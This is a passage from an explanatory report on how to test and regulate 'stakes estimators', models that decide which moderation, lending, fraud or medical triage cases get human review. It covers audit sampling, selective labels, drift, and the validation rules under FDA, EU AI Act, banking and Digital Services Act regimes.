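The margin covers only uncertainty about the average severity, so it shrinks as reviewers check more posts. A 95th percentile also covers the unpredictability of a post's audience, which can remain however much data the platform has.

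Lykouris and Weng show that adding a margin isn't enough, because it doesn't account for how much one review can improve later decisions about similar posts. They add a separate priority queue for posts whose labels would be especially informative, but allow only one post in it at a time so that these reviews don't use up the reviewers' capacity.

Defaults and margins work only if the software detects that something is missing or unusual. The flagged post looks ordinary, so neither would raise its priority. Apart from a random audit, the platform's best chance of catching it early is to recheck its view count within the hour, or to hold it automatically when it reaches a set number of views.

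## Testing a stakes estimator

A routing rule can allow for a stakes estimator's errors only if somebody has measured them. They are hard to measure because nobody reviews the high-stakes cases the estimator misses, and reviewing the cases it catches changes how they turn out.

### Train on the past and test on the future

In use, an estimator learns from old cases and predicts the stakes of new ones, so a fair test uses training cases up to a certain date and test cases from after it. Many researchers instead divide the cases at random, as Somvanshi and colleagues did with Reddit posts.

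*From Leakage to Fidelity* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2027) compared the two kinds of split for seven methods that forecast how far something will spread. The effect was clearest for citations of physics papers. The errors below are average squared differences between the logarithms of the forecast and true counts.

| Method | Error with a random split | Error with a time-ordered split | Increase |
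|---|---|---|---|
| CasFlow | 1.058 | 2.659 | 151.3% |
| CasTemp | 1.066 | 1.924 | 80.5% |
| CasCN | 1.192 | 2.496 | 109.3% |
| VNOIP | 1.740 | 2.399 | 37.9% |

CasFlow ranked first of the seven methods with the random split but fifth with the time-ordered split, where CasTemp, the researchers' own method, ranked first. On their other three datasets (posts on Twitter, posts on Weibo, and products on the shopping site Taobao), CasTemp ranked first with both splits, though the runners-up changed.

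The two splits also involve different tasks. With the random split, each method uses data from a fixed period after a paper appears. The time-ordered split includes older papers that are still gaining citations. Part of the 151.3% may therefore come from a harder task.

The YouTube simulation in *Scheduling in Queueing Systems with Uncertain and Evolving Holding Costs* also divided its videos at random. The split may have given the capped rule an unfair advantage over ranking by recent views, because the latter doesn't need a trained forecast.

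A split by date also needs a gap between the training posts and the test posts. If the estimator predicts a week of views and the test begins on April 8, the newest training post should date from April 1, because the outcomes of later posts wouldn't be complete by April 8. The test must also use the inputs the software had when it routed the case. The flagged post should enter the test with 40 views and the number of followers its author had that day, even if the database now shows different numbers.

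### Measure the cases that routing depends on

Many common accuracy measures weight every case equally, but a review queue depends on the few cases with the highest stakes. Suppose 990 of 1,000 posts get between 1 and 990 views, each a different number, and the other ten get about 100,000 each. Estimator A predicts the 990 exactly but forecasts about 490 views for each of the ten. Estimator B predicts the ten correctly but randomly shuffles its forecasts among the 990.

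| | Estimator A | Estimator B |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation | 0.98 | 0.03 |
| Average error, as a share of the true figure | 1% | about 320% |
| Large posts found by reviewing the ten highest forecasts | 0 | 10 |

By the usual measures A is nearly perfect and B is useless, yet only B finds the posts that need review.

Measures that emphasize large errors can also mislead, because one case may dominate them. In the YouTube simulation, the root mean square error of the uncapped forecasts was about 4.0 million views on the training videos and 1.9 million on the test videos. Models usually do better on the data they learned from, but the training error was higher here because one extremely viral video happened to be in the training half.

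The most important figure for routing is sensitivity at the review threshold, the share of truly high-stakes cases that the estimator puts above it. If reviewers can check 500 cases on a weekday and 200 on a Sunday, the threshold changes between those days, and developers should measure sensitivity at both thresholds.

They should also check calibration among the highest forecasts. If the top 100 forecasts average 40,000 views and the posts then average 25,000, reviewers are spending time on posts that are less serious than predicted. Small samples make this check unreliable. In the earlier group of 100 posts with forecasts of 500 views, one got 45,050 and the rest got 50 each. A random sample of 20 would miss the large post four times in five, and the forecasts would then look ten times too high. Staff who lowered the forecasts to match would make the estimator worse.

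Sensitivity needs to be reported separately for each subgroup. If 8% of the serious posts are in Amharic, an overall sensitivity of 66% could mean 70% across the other languages and 20% for Amharic. A test with 100 serious posts would include only eight in Amharic, so the developers would have to collect more serious Amharic posts before they could measure the gap.

A test can also leave out the groups under most strain. Avadhanula and colleagues report that Meta dropped the Dari, Pashto and Urdu markets partway through its 12-day trial in August 2021 because of world events. They don't name the events, but the Taliban took Kabul during the trial. The 13% gain is therefore no evidence of how the system performs in those languages during a crisis.

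### Find outcomes for cases nobody reviewed

*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) named the problem of past decisions determining which outcomes anyone can observe. For example, a court learns whether a defendant will fail to appear only if the judge releases them.

*Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes the same problem at a company that made small loans. The company could see whether the borrower repaid when loan officers approved a loan that the software would have declined. It had no repayment outcome for loans that the officers declined and the software would have approved.

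Without further data, the company can still calculate the lowest and highest possible default rates. Suppose the software would approve 600 applicants. Loan officers approved 500 of them, of whom 40 defaulted, and declined the other 100. The default rate for all 600 is at least 6.7% (if none of the 100 would have defaulted) and at most 23.3% (if all of them would have). D'Amour explains how a randomized trial of two lending policies can narrow such a range, because the company can observe outcomes under each policy that it would miss under the other.

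For posts, missing outcomes affect estimates of severity more than estimates of reach. A platform can count the views of any post it leaves up, but it knows whether the post broke the rules only if someone checks. Heckman's correction can estimate the missing outcomes under certain assumptions, while a random audit measures them directly by having people check some of the cases the system would have skipped.

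In the earlier example of 10,000 cases, the estimator flagged 66 of the 100 high-stakes cases and left 8,291 cases unflagged, including the other 34. Suppose reviewers audit 500 of the 8,291 at random. Each unflagged case has a 6% chance of selection, so on average the audit finds two of the 34. The chance that it finds none is about 0.94³⁴, or 12%.

Even if the sample contains no positives, the estimator may still have missed some. By a common rule of thumb, if a random sample of n cases contains no positives, the true rate is below 3 ÷ n with 95% confidence. Here that limit is 0.6%, or about 50 of the 8,291 cases, so the estimator's sensitivity could be anywhere from 57% (66 out of 116) to 100%.

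If the audit finds two missed cases, the estimated total is 33, which is close to the truth, but the 95% range runs from 4 to about 120, so sensitivity could be anywhere from 35% to 94%. In *Estimating the prevalence of rare events*, which describes how YouTube measures violations, Liu (2019) says that a relative error of 20% or less requires roughly 100 positive cases. To find 100 at this rate, reviewers would have to audit about 24,000 cases, or 500 a day for seven weeks.

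### Audit risky cases more often, but not too much more

Reviewers can find more serious cases by sampling the riskier ones more heavily. To keep the estimate unbiased, they weight each serious case they find by 1 divided by its probability of being sampled.

Suppose 1,291 of the unflagged cases are just below the threshold and include 24 of the 34 serious ones, while the other 7,000 include ten. Three ways of dividing the 500 audits give these results:

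| Audits near the threshold | Audits of the other 7,000 | Serious cases found, on average | Typical error in the estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 78 | 422 | 2 | 23 |
| 200 | 300 | 4 | 19 |
| 400 | 100 | 8 | 27 |

The first row samples both groups at the same rate. The last row finds the largest number of serious cases but gives the worst estimate, because reviewers audit only 100 of the other 7,000 cases. They will usually find none of the ten serious cases there, and if they do find one, it counts as 70 in the estimate.

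Liu shows that the best sampling rate is proportional to the square root of the expected violation rate. In this example, cases near the threshold are 13 times as likely to be serious, so reviewers should sample them about 3.6 times as heavily, as in the middle row.

An audit that follows the estimator's scores too closely would almost never check its confident mistakes. Liu therefore recommends mixing in some purely random sampling, typically 10% to 50%. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a daily audit at Pinterest that samples posts according to their views and a risk score. It also guards against this problem, by adding a small constant to the score so that every post viewed that day has some chance of selection. A language model then labels the sampled posts without using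 the risk score as evidence. One sample can give results by country, age of content, and where on the site people saw it.

Auditors' mistakes matter more when serious cases are rare. Dobi and colleagues calculate that if 0.1% of views go to violating posts and the labeler wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones, about half of the violations it finds will be false. In the audit of 500 cases, wrongly calling 0.5% of harmless cases serious would add two or three false findings to the two real ones. With so few findings, experts can check them all.

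Spot checks can also adjust the review threshold while the system is running. In a method from Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing*, people review every decision with confidence below a threshold and a random share of the rest. When a spot check finds an error, the threshold rises. The method keeps the share of errors that escape review close to a chosen target, even if the confidence scores are poor. The gap from the target is at most

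(1 ÷ step size + 1 ÷ spot-check rate) ÷ expected number of errors

The step size controls how far the threshold moves after each error. With both settings at 0.05, the gap is at most one percentage point if there are 4,000 errors, but with 40 errors the limit is 100 points, which guarantees nothing. The method also treats all errors as equally harmful. A platform could count only the serious ones, but there are usually too few of those for a useful guarantee.

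### When acting on a forecast changes the outcome

A correct forecast that leads to action can look like a false alarm. For example, a removed post never reaches its predicted audience, and a treated patient may not deteriorate.

Ellis, Palmer and colleagues (2025), in *The early warning paradox*, used records from King's College Hospital in London to demonstrate the problem. A patient's hemoglobin level predicted death within 24 hours no better than chance, while age predicted it far better. Low hemoglobin can signal severe bleeding, which doctors can treat. The researchers attribute the difference to successful treatment, which hides the danger of low hemoglobin but cannot change a patient's age.

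Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients would deteriorate without extra care. A model flags 150 patients, including 80 of the 100, and staff then prevent 60 of those 80 from deteriorating.

| | If staff don't act on the alerts | If they do |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who deteriorate | 80 | 20 |
| Unflagged patients who deteriorate | 20 | 20 |
| Measured sensitivity | 80% | 50% |
| Share of alerts that look correct | 53% | 13% |

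Both columns show the same model, but it appears worse when the treatment is more effective. A hospital relying on these figures might turn off a tool that was saving lives.

The number of unflagged patients who deteriorate doesn't change. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, point out that results for these patients remain usable as long as the model affects care only through its alerts. To recover sensitivity, a hospital also needs an estimate of how many bad outcomes the alerts prevented:

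sensitivity = 1 − missed patients ÷ (patients who deteriorated + cases prevented)

In the example, that is 1 − 20 ÷ (40 + 60), or 80%. If the hospital thought it had prevented only 30 cases, it would get 71%. The correction worked well in simulations by Ansari and colleagues, but it depends on a good estimate of the treatment's effect. If doctors give the treatment to sicker patients for reasons that aren't in the records, the estimate may be wrong, and the hospital can't tell from the data whether this has happened.

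A more direct method is to hide the model's output for some randomly chosen patients and see what happens to them under ordinary care. Ansari and colleagues warn that this becomes harder to justify once clinicians rely on the tool, because the patients without it may get worse care.

Before that point, nobody can assume that the alerts help. Ellis and colleagues cite two randomized trials in which alerts for kidney injury changed what doctors did without improving patients' outcomes. In one trial, at non-teaching hospitals, 15.6% of patients in the alert group died, compared with 8.6% of the others. The ethical case for a randomized trial is therefore strongest before a hospital adopts the tool.

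Random audits raise fewer ethical problems than hold-outs because they add reviews instead of withholding them. They are also enough to estimate how many serious cases the estimator misses. A hold-out is needed mainly to learn what would have happened to the flagged cases without review.

For posts, a platform can learn a lot about its estimator without deliberately leaving known violations up. When a post waits six hours because no reviewer is free, the platform can compare the views forecast for those hours with the actual views. Reviewing waiting posts of similar priority in random order makes the comparison fairer. The platform can also audit posts that the system skipped a week ago to see whether they broke the rules and how many people saw them, though by then it's too late to prevent most of the harm.

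Deliberate delays should be limited to cases where the possible harm is small or reversible. A platform could delay review of a few suspected spam posts for an hour, but not of a credible threat. Similarly, a bank could let through a few randomly chosen $90 payments that it would have blocked and refund any customer who loses money, but doing that with a $9,000 transfer would be reckless.

### Don't grade the estimator with its own forecasts

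Meta's integrity value includes predicted views, so it can't reveal errors in those predictions. Reviewing the flagged post, which was forecast to get 500 views, adds less to the total than reviewing an equally severe post accurately forecast to get 5,000. The platform therefore scores higher by reviewing the second post, even though the flagged post would get more views.

If engineers doubled every view forecast, integrity value would rise even though reviewers would see nearly the same posts in nearly the same order. Avadhanula and colleagues also add up integrity value only over posts sent for review, so skipping a serious post doesn't lower the total. The metric can reveal some errors in predicted severity because reviewers judge the severity of the posts they see.

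The violating-views measure in *Scheduling in Queueing Systems* weights each post's views by its probability of violation. The resulting total is right on average only if the probabilities are calibrated and, among posts with the same probability, violating posts get no more views than harmless ones. The researchers say they didn't formally test the second assumption.

Suppose each of 100 posts has a 1% chance of breaking the rules, and the posts average 1,000 views. The weighted measure predicts 1,000 violating views in total. If one post breaks the rules and gets 50,500 views while the others get 500 each, the average is still 1,000, but the actual total of violating views is about 50 times the prediction.

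The YouTube simulation used real view counts but randomly labeled videos as violating, with the same probabilities that the scheduling rules relied on. The probabilities were therefore calibrated and unrelated to views by design. As a result, the main simulation can reveal errors in view forecasts, but not the effect of a classifier that is confidently wrong about the posts that spread furthest. The researchers' separate tests with inaccurate probabilities cover poor calibration, but not a link between classifier errors and reach.

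A better check uses observed views and independent labels. Facebook (2019) defended its prevalence metric by arguing that content causes harm when people see it. According to *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023), Facebook samples content that people saw and labels it to measure how much broke the rules.

Sampling by views is a good way to find a viral post that the estimator missed. If posts get a billion views in a day and staff check the posts behind 10,000 of those views, a post with two million views will come up about 20 times. A sample of 10,000 posts from 100 million would almost certainly miss it. But a death threat seen by one person will almost never appear in a sample of views, so a platform also needs audits that sample by post.

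### Test both models on the same cases

Measuring the accuracy of the estimator and the classifier separately doesn't show whether they fail on the same cases. In the earlier example, that made the difference between averting 1,320 and 300 units of harm.

Random audits alone will rarely settle the question. When the errors coincide, the 8,291 unflagged cases contain an average of 1.7 serious classifier errors, so an audit of 500 has about a 10% chance of finding one. Developers need a larger collection of serious cases, which they can build from successful appeals, user reports, past incidents and samples of views. They can then run both models on each case, using only the information available when the system first routed it.

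Suppose they collect 200 such cases:

| | Classifier right | Classifier wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Estimator flags the case | 129 | 3 |
| Estimator misses the case | 58 | 10 |

The classifier is wrong on 2% of the cases the estimator flags and 15% of those it misses. The two models fail together on ten cases, compared with about four if their errors were independent. This is a reason to look for a common cause, such as a missing input or a language neither model handles well.

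The collection is also biased, because it contains only cases that somebody eventually noticed. Developers can add cases designed to mislead both models, for example by cutting a record of a heart attack down to "indigestion" or rewriting a threat in coded language. Such cases show that both models can fail on the same case, but not how often this happens.

The simplest overall test is whether the queue prevents more harm per review than random selection, which it didn't in the example with coinciding errors. An estimator that fails this test over a long period isn't helping to prevent serious errors, however accurate its forecasts are.

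### Watch for drift

An estimator that passes these tests can become inaccurate as people and conditions change. In the Twitter data that Peng and colleagues used, only about 16% of the users active in at least one of two consecutive two-day periods were active in both. On Taobao, the average product's promotion was shared 51.8 times on the first day and 71.8 times on the fourth. A forecast based on the first day's average would have been about 28% too low on the fourth.

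Short-term outcomes give the earliest warning that an estimator's accuracy has changed. A platform that predicts a week of views can check its forecast for the first hour an hour later, while audits of missed cases may take weeks to show a change. Pinterest alerts a member of staff when its daily measurements shift over a week by more than a set amount. Staff then relabel the same posts and send the most influential ones to experts, to check whether the shift came from the labelling rather than the posts.

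Small audits can cause false alarms. If the estimator's miss rate stays at 34 in 8,291 cases, a weekly audit of 500 cases will find five or more misses about once every 17 weeks. A team that retrained the estimator each time this happened would do so about three times a year, even though the miss rate hadn't changed. The team should therefore combine several weeks of audits before deciding to retrain, unless a finding is severe.

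Different signs call for different responses:

| Sign | Response |
|---|---|
| Forecasts are too high or too low on average, but the order is still good | Recalibrate |
| Several audits in a row show more missed cases, overall or in one group | Retrain, and lower the review threshold in the meantime |
| Classifier errors are concentrated in cases the estimator misses | Send those kinds of cases to people by a fixed rule, then look for the common cause |
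| An important input is missing or has changed meaning | Suspend the estimator until engineers fix it |
| The queue prevents no more harm per review than random selection | Suspend the estimator |

Staff should find out why the figures changed before they retrain the model. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes a method for telling whether the model's influence or something external caused a drift. A model retrained on successfully treated patients may learn to classify such patients as safe, so the training data should include audits and, where ethical, cases in which the model's output didn't affect what people did.

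When staff suspend an estimator, they need a simple replacement. A platform could rank posts by views in the past hour, a bank could rank payments by amount, and an emergency department could go back to nurses' ratings. The audits should continue, because the replacement will also miss serious cases, and staff need to know whether it misses more than the estimator did.

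## Whether stakes estimators need the same validation as the main classifier

Validation means checking, before and after a model goes into use, that it is accurate enough for its job. The main classifier needs validation because it decides whether to remove a post or decline a payment. A stakes estimator only affects whether a person reviews that decision, so its mistakes may seem less important. Since thorough testing is expensive, a company may reasonably ask whether the estimator needs as much of it as the classifier.

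### When a low score settles the case

If reviewers have time for only 500 of 10,000 cases, the automated decision stands for every case ranked below 500th. The ranking therefore determines which cases get human review, which is a reason to validate the stakes estimator as strictly as the classifier.

One reply is that missing a serious case does no harm if the classifier got it right. In the earlier example with independent errors, the estimator missed 34 of the 100 serious cases. The classifier was wrong on only 2% of those, so on average fewer than one of the misses mattered.

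But the classifier's mistakes on serious cases also do no harm if the estimator sends them to a reviewer who corrects them in time. With perfect reviewers and independent errors,

remaining harm = harm if every serious decision were wrong × classifier's error rate × estimator's miss rate

In the example, that is 100,000 × 0.02 × 0.34, or 680 units. Halving either rate would reduce it to 340, so the same proportional improvement in either model has the same effect on serious cases. The classifier still needs broader testing, because it also decides thousands of ordinary cases that reviewers rarely see.

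When both models make errors on the same cases, the formula no longer holds, and 1,700 units of harm remain instead of 680. A company that wants to test its estimator lightly because its classifier is usually right first needs to show that the classifier is usually right about the cases the estimator misses, which requires testing the two models together.

### Mistakes that nobody can appeal

People whose posts are removed can appeal, and their appeals can be evidence of mistaken removals. DSA Observatory's *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* uses the number of appeals, and how many succeed, to check whether Meta might be removing more harmless posts than before. Appeals reveal much less about harmful posts that stayed up because of a low stakes score. The person a post threatens may never see it, and someone who reports it is unlikely to learn its score.

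This argument is weaker for card payments. Cardholders can spot a fraudulent charge on their statement and dispute it, so the bank eventually learns about many of its misses. A patient in a waiting room can tell a nurse that the pain is getting worse, unless they are too ill or confused. Someone using ChatGPT Health at home may not be able to tell when its advice is wrong. A company has to rely more on its own tests to find errors that people are less likely to notice.

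### One estimator for many classifiers

A platform may use the same reach forecast for spam, hate speech and threats, as Meta does in its integrity value. If that forecast is too low for new accounts, all three queues will miss serious posts from those accounts.

Suppose a platform has 20 classifiers, each with a 5% chance of a serious unnoticed fault. On average, one of the 20 queues has a faulty classifier. A shared estimator with the same chance of a serious fault also disrupts one queue on average, but it disrupts either all 20 queues or none. Sharing therefore makes failures rarer but much larger, which is worse if reviewers could cope with one bad queue but not with 20.

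The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) advises banks to assess the combined risk from all their models as well as the risk from each, because shared data or assumptions can cause several to fail together. Sharing also reduces the work of validation, since one test of the reach forecast covers all 20 queues. The platform still has to check each classifier separately for errors that coincide with the estimator's.

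### Whether ranking needs less accuracy

Some errors that would lead to wrong decisions don't affect a ranking. If every reach forecast is twice as high as it should be, the order of the queue stays the same, but a classifier that doubles every probability of a violation will cause the platform to remove many harmless posts. Even when the ranking is poor, it only delays some reviews if staff review every case the same day.

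However, some errors do change the order. In the earlier loan example, lowering every probability of default by the same number of points put the wrong loan first. Errors that differ between cases can also push a serious case so far down the list that reviewers don't have time for it. An estimator's exact figures can be wrong as long as the right cases still rank high enough to be reviewed.

### What testing takes away from review

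Reviewers who audit cases for a test have less time for the cases most likely to need review. Suppose the 10,000 cases in the earlier example arrive every day, and reviewers use 500 of their 1,709 daily checks to audit unflagged cases at random. If the two models' errors are independent, skipping 500 randomly chosen flagged cases allows about 386 units of harm a day. The audits prevent about 41 units, so harm rises by a net 345 units a day, around a quarter of what review normally prevents. Over the seven weeks it takes to find about 100 missed serious cases, the added harm is roughly 17,000 units.

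If the errors coincide, the audit sacrifices nothing, because reviewing the 500 flagged cases would have averted only about 88 units, while reviewing the random ones averts about 103. The classifier would also be wrong on about five of the 100 missed cases, instead of two, which gives engineers a reason to investigate. Fixing the overlap would avert another 1,020 units a day, or more than 320,000 over the rest of the year. On these figures, the audit can be expected to avert more than it gives up within a year if there is more than about a 5% chance that it leads engineers to find and fix a problem this bad.

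A hospital with 100 cases a day would have to check every unflagged case for more than nine months to complete the same audit. That is unrealistic, so the argument that validation takes too much work is much stronger for small organizations. The developer can instead test the estimator on records from many hospitals, and each hospital can run a smaller check for problems specific to its own patients.

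### Matching the test to what happens next

A compromise is to set the standard by what happens to a case with a low score. If nobody reviews it, the estimator needs tests as strict as the classifier's. If somebody reviews it later, the tests should measure how much harm happens before then. If somebody reviews it only on request, the tests should also measure how many of the people affected ask for a review.

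Delaying a review can cause harm even if the case is eventually reviewed. Suppose a scan showing bleeding in the brain is tenth on a radiologist's list, and each scan takes six minutes to read. Without triage software, the scan waits 54 minutes. If the software misses the bleeding and wrongly moves five scans from lower on the list to the top, the scan waits 84 minutes, and the patient is worse off than without the software.

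Letting people request review can make up for some misses. If people request it in half of the missed serious cases, and a reviewer responds in time, the effective miss rate in the example falls from 34% to 17%. But requests may come too late, as the first report of the Christchurch video did. They also help less if the same estimator ranks them, as may have happened with user reports to Meta during the pandemic.

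Testing a stakes estimator less strictly than the main classifier is sensible if people do later review the cases it scores low. A company may promise that review but never have enough staff to carry it out, as happened with some posts in Meta's cross-check queue. Before using lighter tests, a company should measure how many low-scored cases people review and how long those cases wait.

### Radiology software in the United States

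The FDA, which regulates medical devices in the US, has a category for software that helps radiologists read urgent scans first. The software uses its analysis of the image only for triage and notification. The FDA nevertheless puts it in class II, the middle of three risk classes. Manufacturers must submit a 510(k), an application to show that a device is as safe and effective as one already on the market.

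The regulation, 21 CFR 892.2080, requires manufacturers to test the software on its own and to show that it makes triage more effective, for example by shortening the time before specified clinicians review urgent scans. The test data must include enough cases from important groups, such as patients with related diseases, to give a separate result and margin of error for each group. The label must report the accuracy of the algorithms behind the triage decision and describe situations in which the software may fail.

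Software in this category can't remove a scan from the reading queue, so radiologists still read the scans it doesn't flag. The United States therefore requires separate validation for an estimator that can delay review but not prevent it. Evidence of accuracy also serves a different purpose from evidence of time saved. Software could be accurate but save no time if radiologists ignore its alerts, and it could shorten the average wait while regularly missing one type of bleeding.

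The approval process may become lighter. According to the American College of Radiology, a manufacturer petitioned the FDA in October 2025 to partially exempt several types of radiology software, including triage tools, from the 510(k) process. The exemption would come with extra controls. The regulation covers only radiological images, so it doesn't apply to software that rates urgency from a patient's pulse and symptoms.

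### Emergency triage under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act sets requirements for systems it classes as high-risk, including emergency patient triage systems. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) count software as high-risk if it prioritizes patients in an emergency department, even if it performs no clinical assessment or diagnosis. They also include software that screens queued emergency calls and alerts staff to life-threatening ones, although a person decides which call to answer first.

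Article 6(3) of the Act exempts some systems on the high-risk list, including those that perform only a narrow procedural task or prepare for a later assessment. A stakes estimator probably doesn't qualify, even though it runs before a person examines the case, because the European Commission interprets both exemptions narrowly. The Commission doesn't count scoring or ranking information for a decision as a narrow procedural task, or evaluating a specific case as preparation. Adding a human reviewer isn't enough to qualify, and a system that profiles people can't use the exemption.

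By contrast, software that shows rescuers casualties' locations and body temperatures can qualify, because it supplies facts without evaluating who needs help first. A stakes estimator makes that kind of evaluation.

The draft also covers software that flags benefit claims for a fraud investigation. This software is high-risk because a flag can lead to delay or refusal, even though a case handler investigates. Software that only chooses which case handler receives a claim is not high-risk. The danger in the benefits example comes from being flagged, but a stakes estimator is most dangerous when it fails to flag a case. The emergency call example is therefore closer, because a caller the software overlooks may wait too long.

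If several AI components jointly influence a high-risk decision, the Commission treats them as one system, so developers can't avoid the rules by dividing a system into parts. The rules would therefore cover a stakes estimator whose scores affect such a decision, but that doesn't guarantee the estimator would be tested separately. In the worked example, the classifier was right on 98% of serious cases, so the combined system could look accurate even if the estimator missed a third of them.

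The high-risk list covers software used to assess a person's creditworthiness, except software used to detect financial fraud. It also doesn't cover a model that a bank uses only to calculate its capital requirements. Content moderation isn't one of the list's eight areas, so a platform's reach forecast doesn't become high-risk just because it sets the order in which posts are reviewed.

These guidelines are a draft and won't bind the courts. According to the European Commission, the high-risk rules will apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses on the list, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The later date may therefore apply to a triage tool that qualifies as a medical device. Systems on the market before the rules apply are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August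 2030.

### Models at banks

On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other regulators replaced SR 11-7, the Federal Reserve's 2011 guidance on model risk. The new guidance defines a model as a complex quantitative method that uses statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into estimates. A model that predicts losses from fraud or bad loans fits that definition, whether the bank uses it to make decisions or to choose cases for review.

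The definition leaves out simple arithmetic and fixed rules that don't rest on such theories. A bank that sends every payment above a fixed amount to a reviewer may therefore have no model to validate, even though a badly chosen amount could let many frauds through. The guidance also leaves out generative and agentic AI, which would include a language model that rates the harm from a mistake. Banks still have to decide what controls such tools need.

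The guidance recommends validating the models it covers in proportion to their importance, which depends on their purpose and how much business they affect. Banks should normally validate a model before first using it and then compare its predictions with what happens. For an unimportant model, listing it and monitoring its performance may be enough. The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and regulators won't criticize a bank merely for not following it. They can still act if a bank's poor control of its models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

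International capital rules treat the size of a loss separately from the probability of default. The Bank for International Settlements' Basel standards (BIS, 2022) require banks that estimate their own loss given default to use at least seven years of data for loans to companies and governments, and five for retail loans. Banks that estimate exposure at default must add a margin for likely errors, and a larger one if borrowers tend to owe more when defaults are common.

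The Basel standards also address two problems discussed earlier. A bank that bases its exposure estimates on the median must confirm that they aren't below the long-run average. It also can't cap past exposures at customers' credit limits, because customers sometimes end up owing more.

European supervisors also check the parts separately, so a good default model can't mask a poor loss model. The European Central Bank's *Instructions for reporting the validation results of internal models* (2019) has separate sections for the probability of default (PD), loss given default (LGD), and the share of unused credit that customers draw before they default. The European Banking Authority's *Guidelines on PD estimation, LGD estimation and treatment of defaulted assets* (2017) likewise covers both PD and LGD.

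However, these rules concern how much capital a bank needs. A loss model can predict the average loss correctly across thousands of loans and still fail to pick out the few that a person should check. If a bank starts using its capital model to route cases, the Federal Reserve's guidance on extending a model to a new purpose applies, and the bank should consider analyzing that use further.

### Platforms and the Digital Services Act

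Article 15 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to report indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of the automated tools they use for content moderation. A tool that ranks posts for review arguably helps moderate them, but the article doesn't mention ranking. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* notes that the Act doesn't specify which measure to use, which data to test on, or what counts as the correct answer.

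A platform could therefore report how often its automated removals were wrong and leave out its stakes estimator. Even if it included the estimator, it could report an average error rate instead of sensitivity at the review threshold, and the average might hide a few very large misses.

The Act also requires the largest platforms to assess how their moderation systems affect risks such as the spread of illegal content. That assessment could include the stakes estimator, but the Act doesn't explicitly require a separate test of it.

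Validation rules differ more by industry than by what happens to cases with low scores. Radiologists still read every scan that triage software doesn't flag, yet the software's manufacturer must validate it separately. A platform may never review a post with a low score, but it has no clear duty to test the estimator that produced the score.

| Stakes estimator | Main rules | Required or recommended testing |
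|---|---|---|
| US radiology triage software | FDA device regulation | In its own right, for accuracy and effective triage |
| EU software that prioritizes emergency patients | AI Act, from December 2027 or August 2028 | In its own right |
| Component of a larger high-risk system in the EU | AI Act, from the same dates | As part of the whole system |
| Statistical loss model at a large US bank | Federal Reserve guidance | In its own right, in proportion to its importance, but not enforceable |
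| Loss given default model for bank capital | Basel, ECB and EBA rules | In its own right, for capital and not for routing |
| Fixed payment limit or language model at a US bank | Outside the Federal Reserve guidance | No specific duty found |
| EU software for detecting payment fraud | Outside the AI Act's high-risk credit category | No specific duty found |
| EU platform's reach or severity estimator | Digital Services Act | No separate duty found, though the largest platforms may have to include it in a wider risk assessment |
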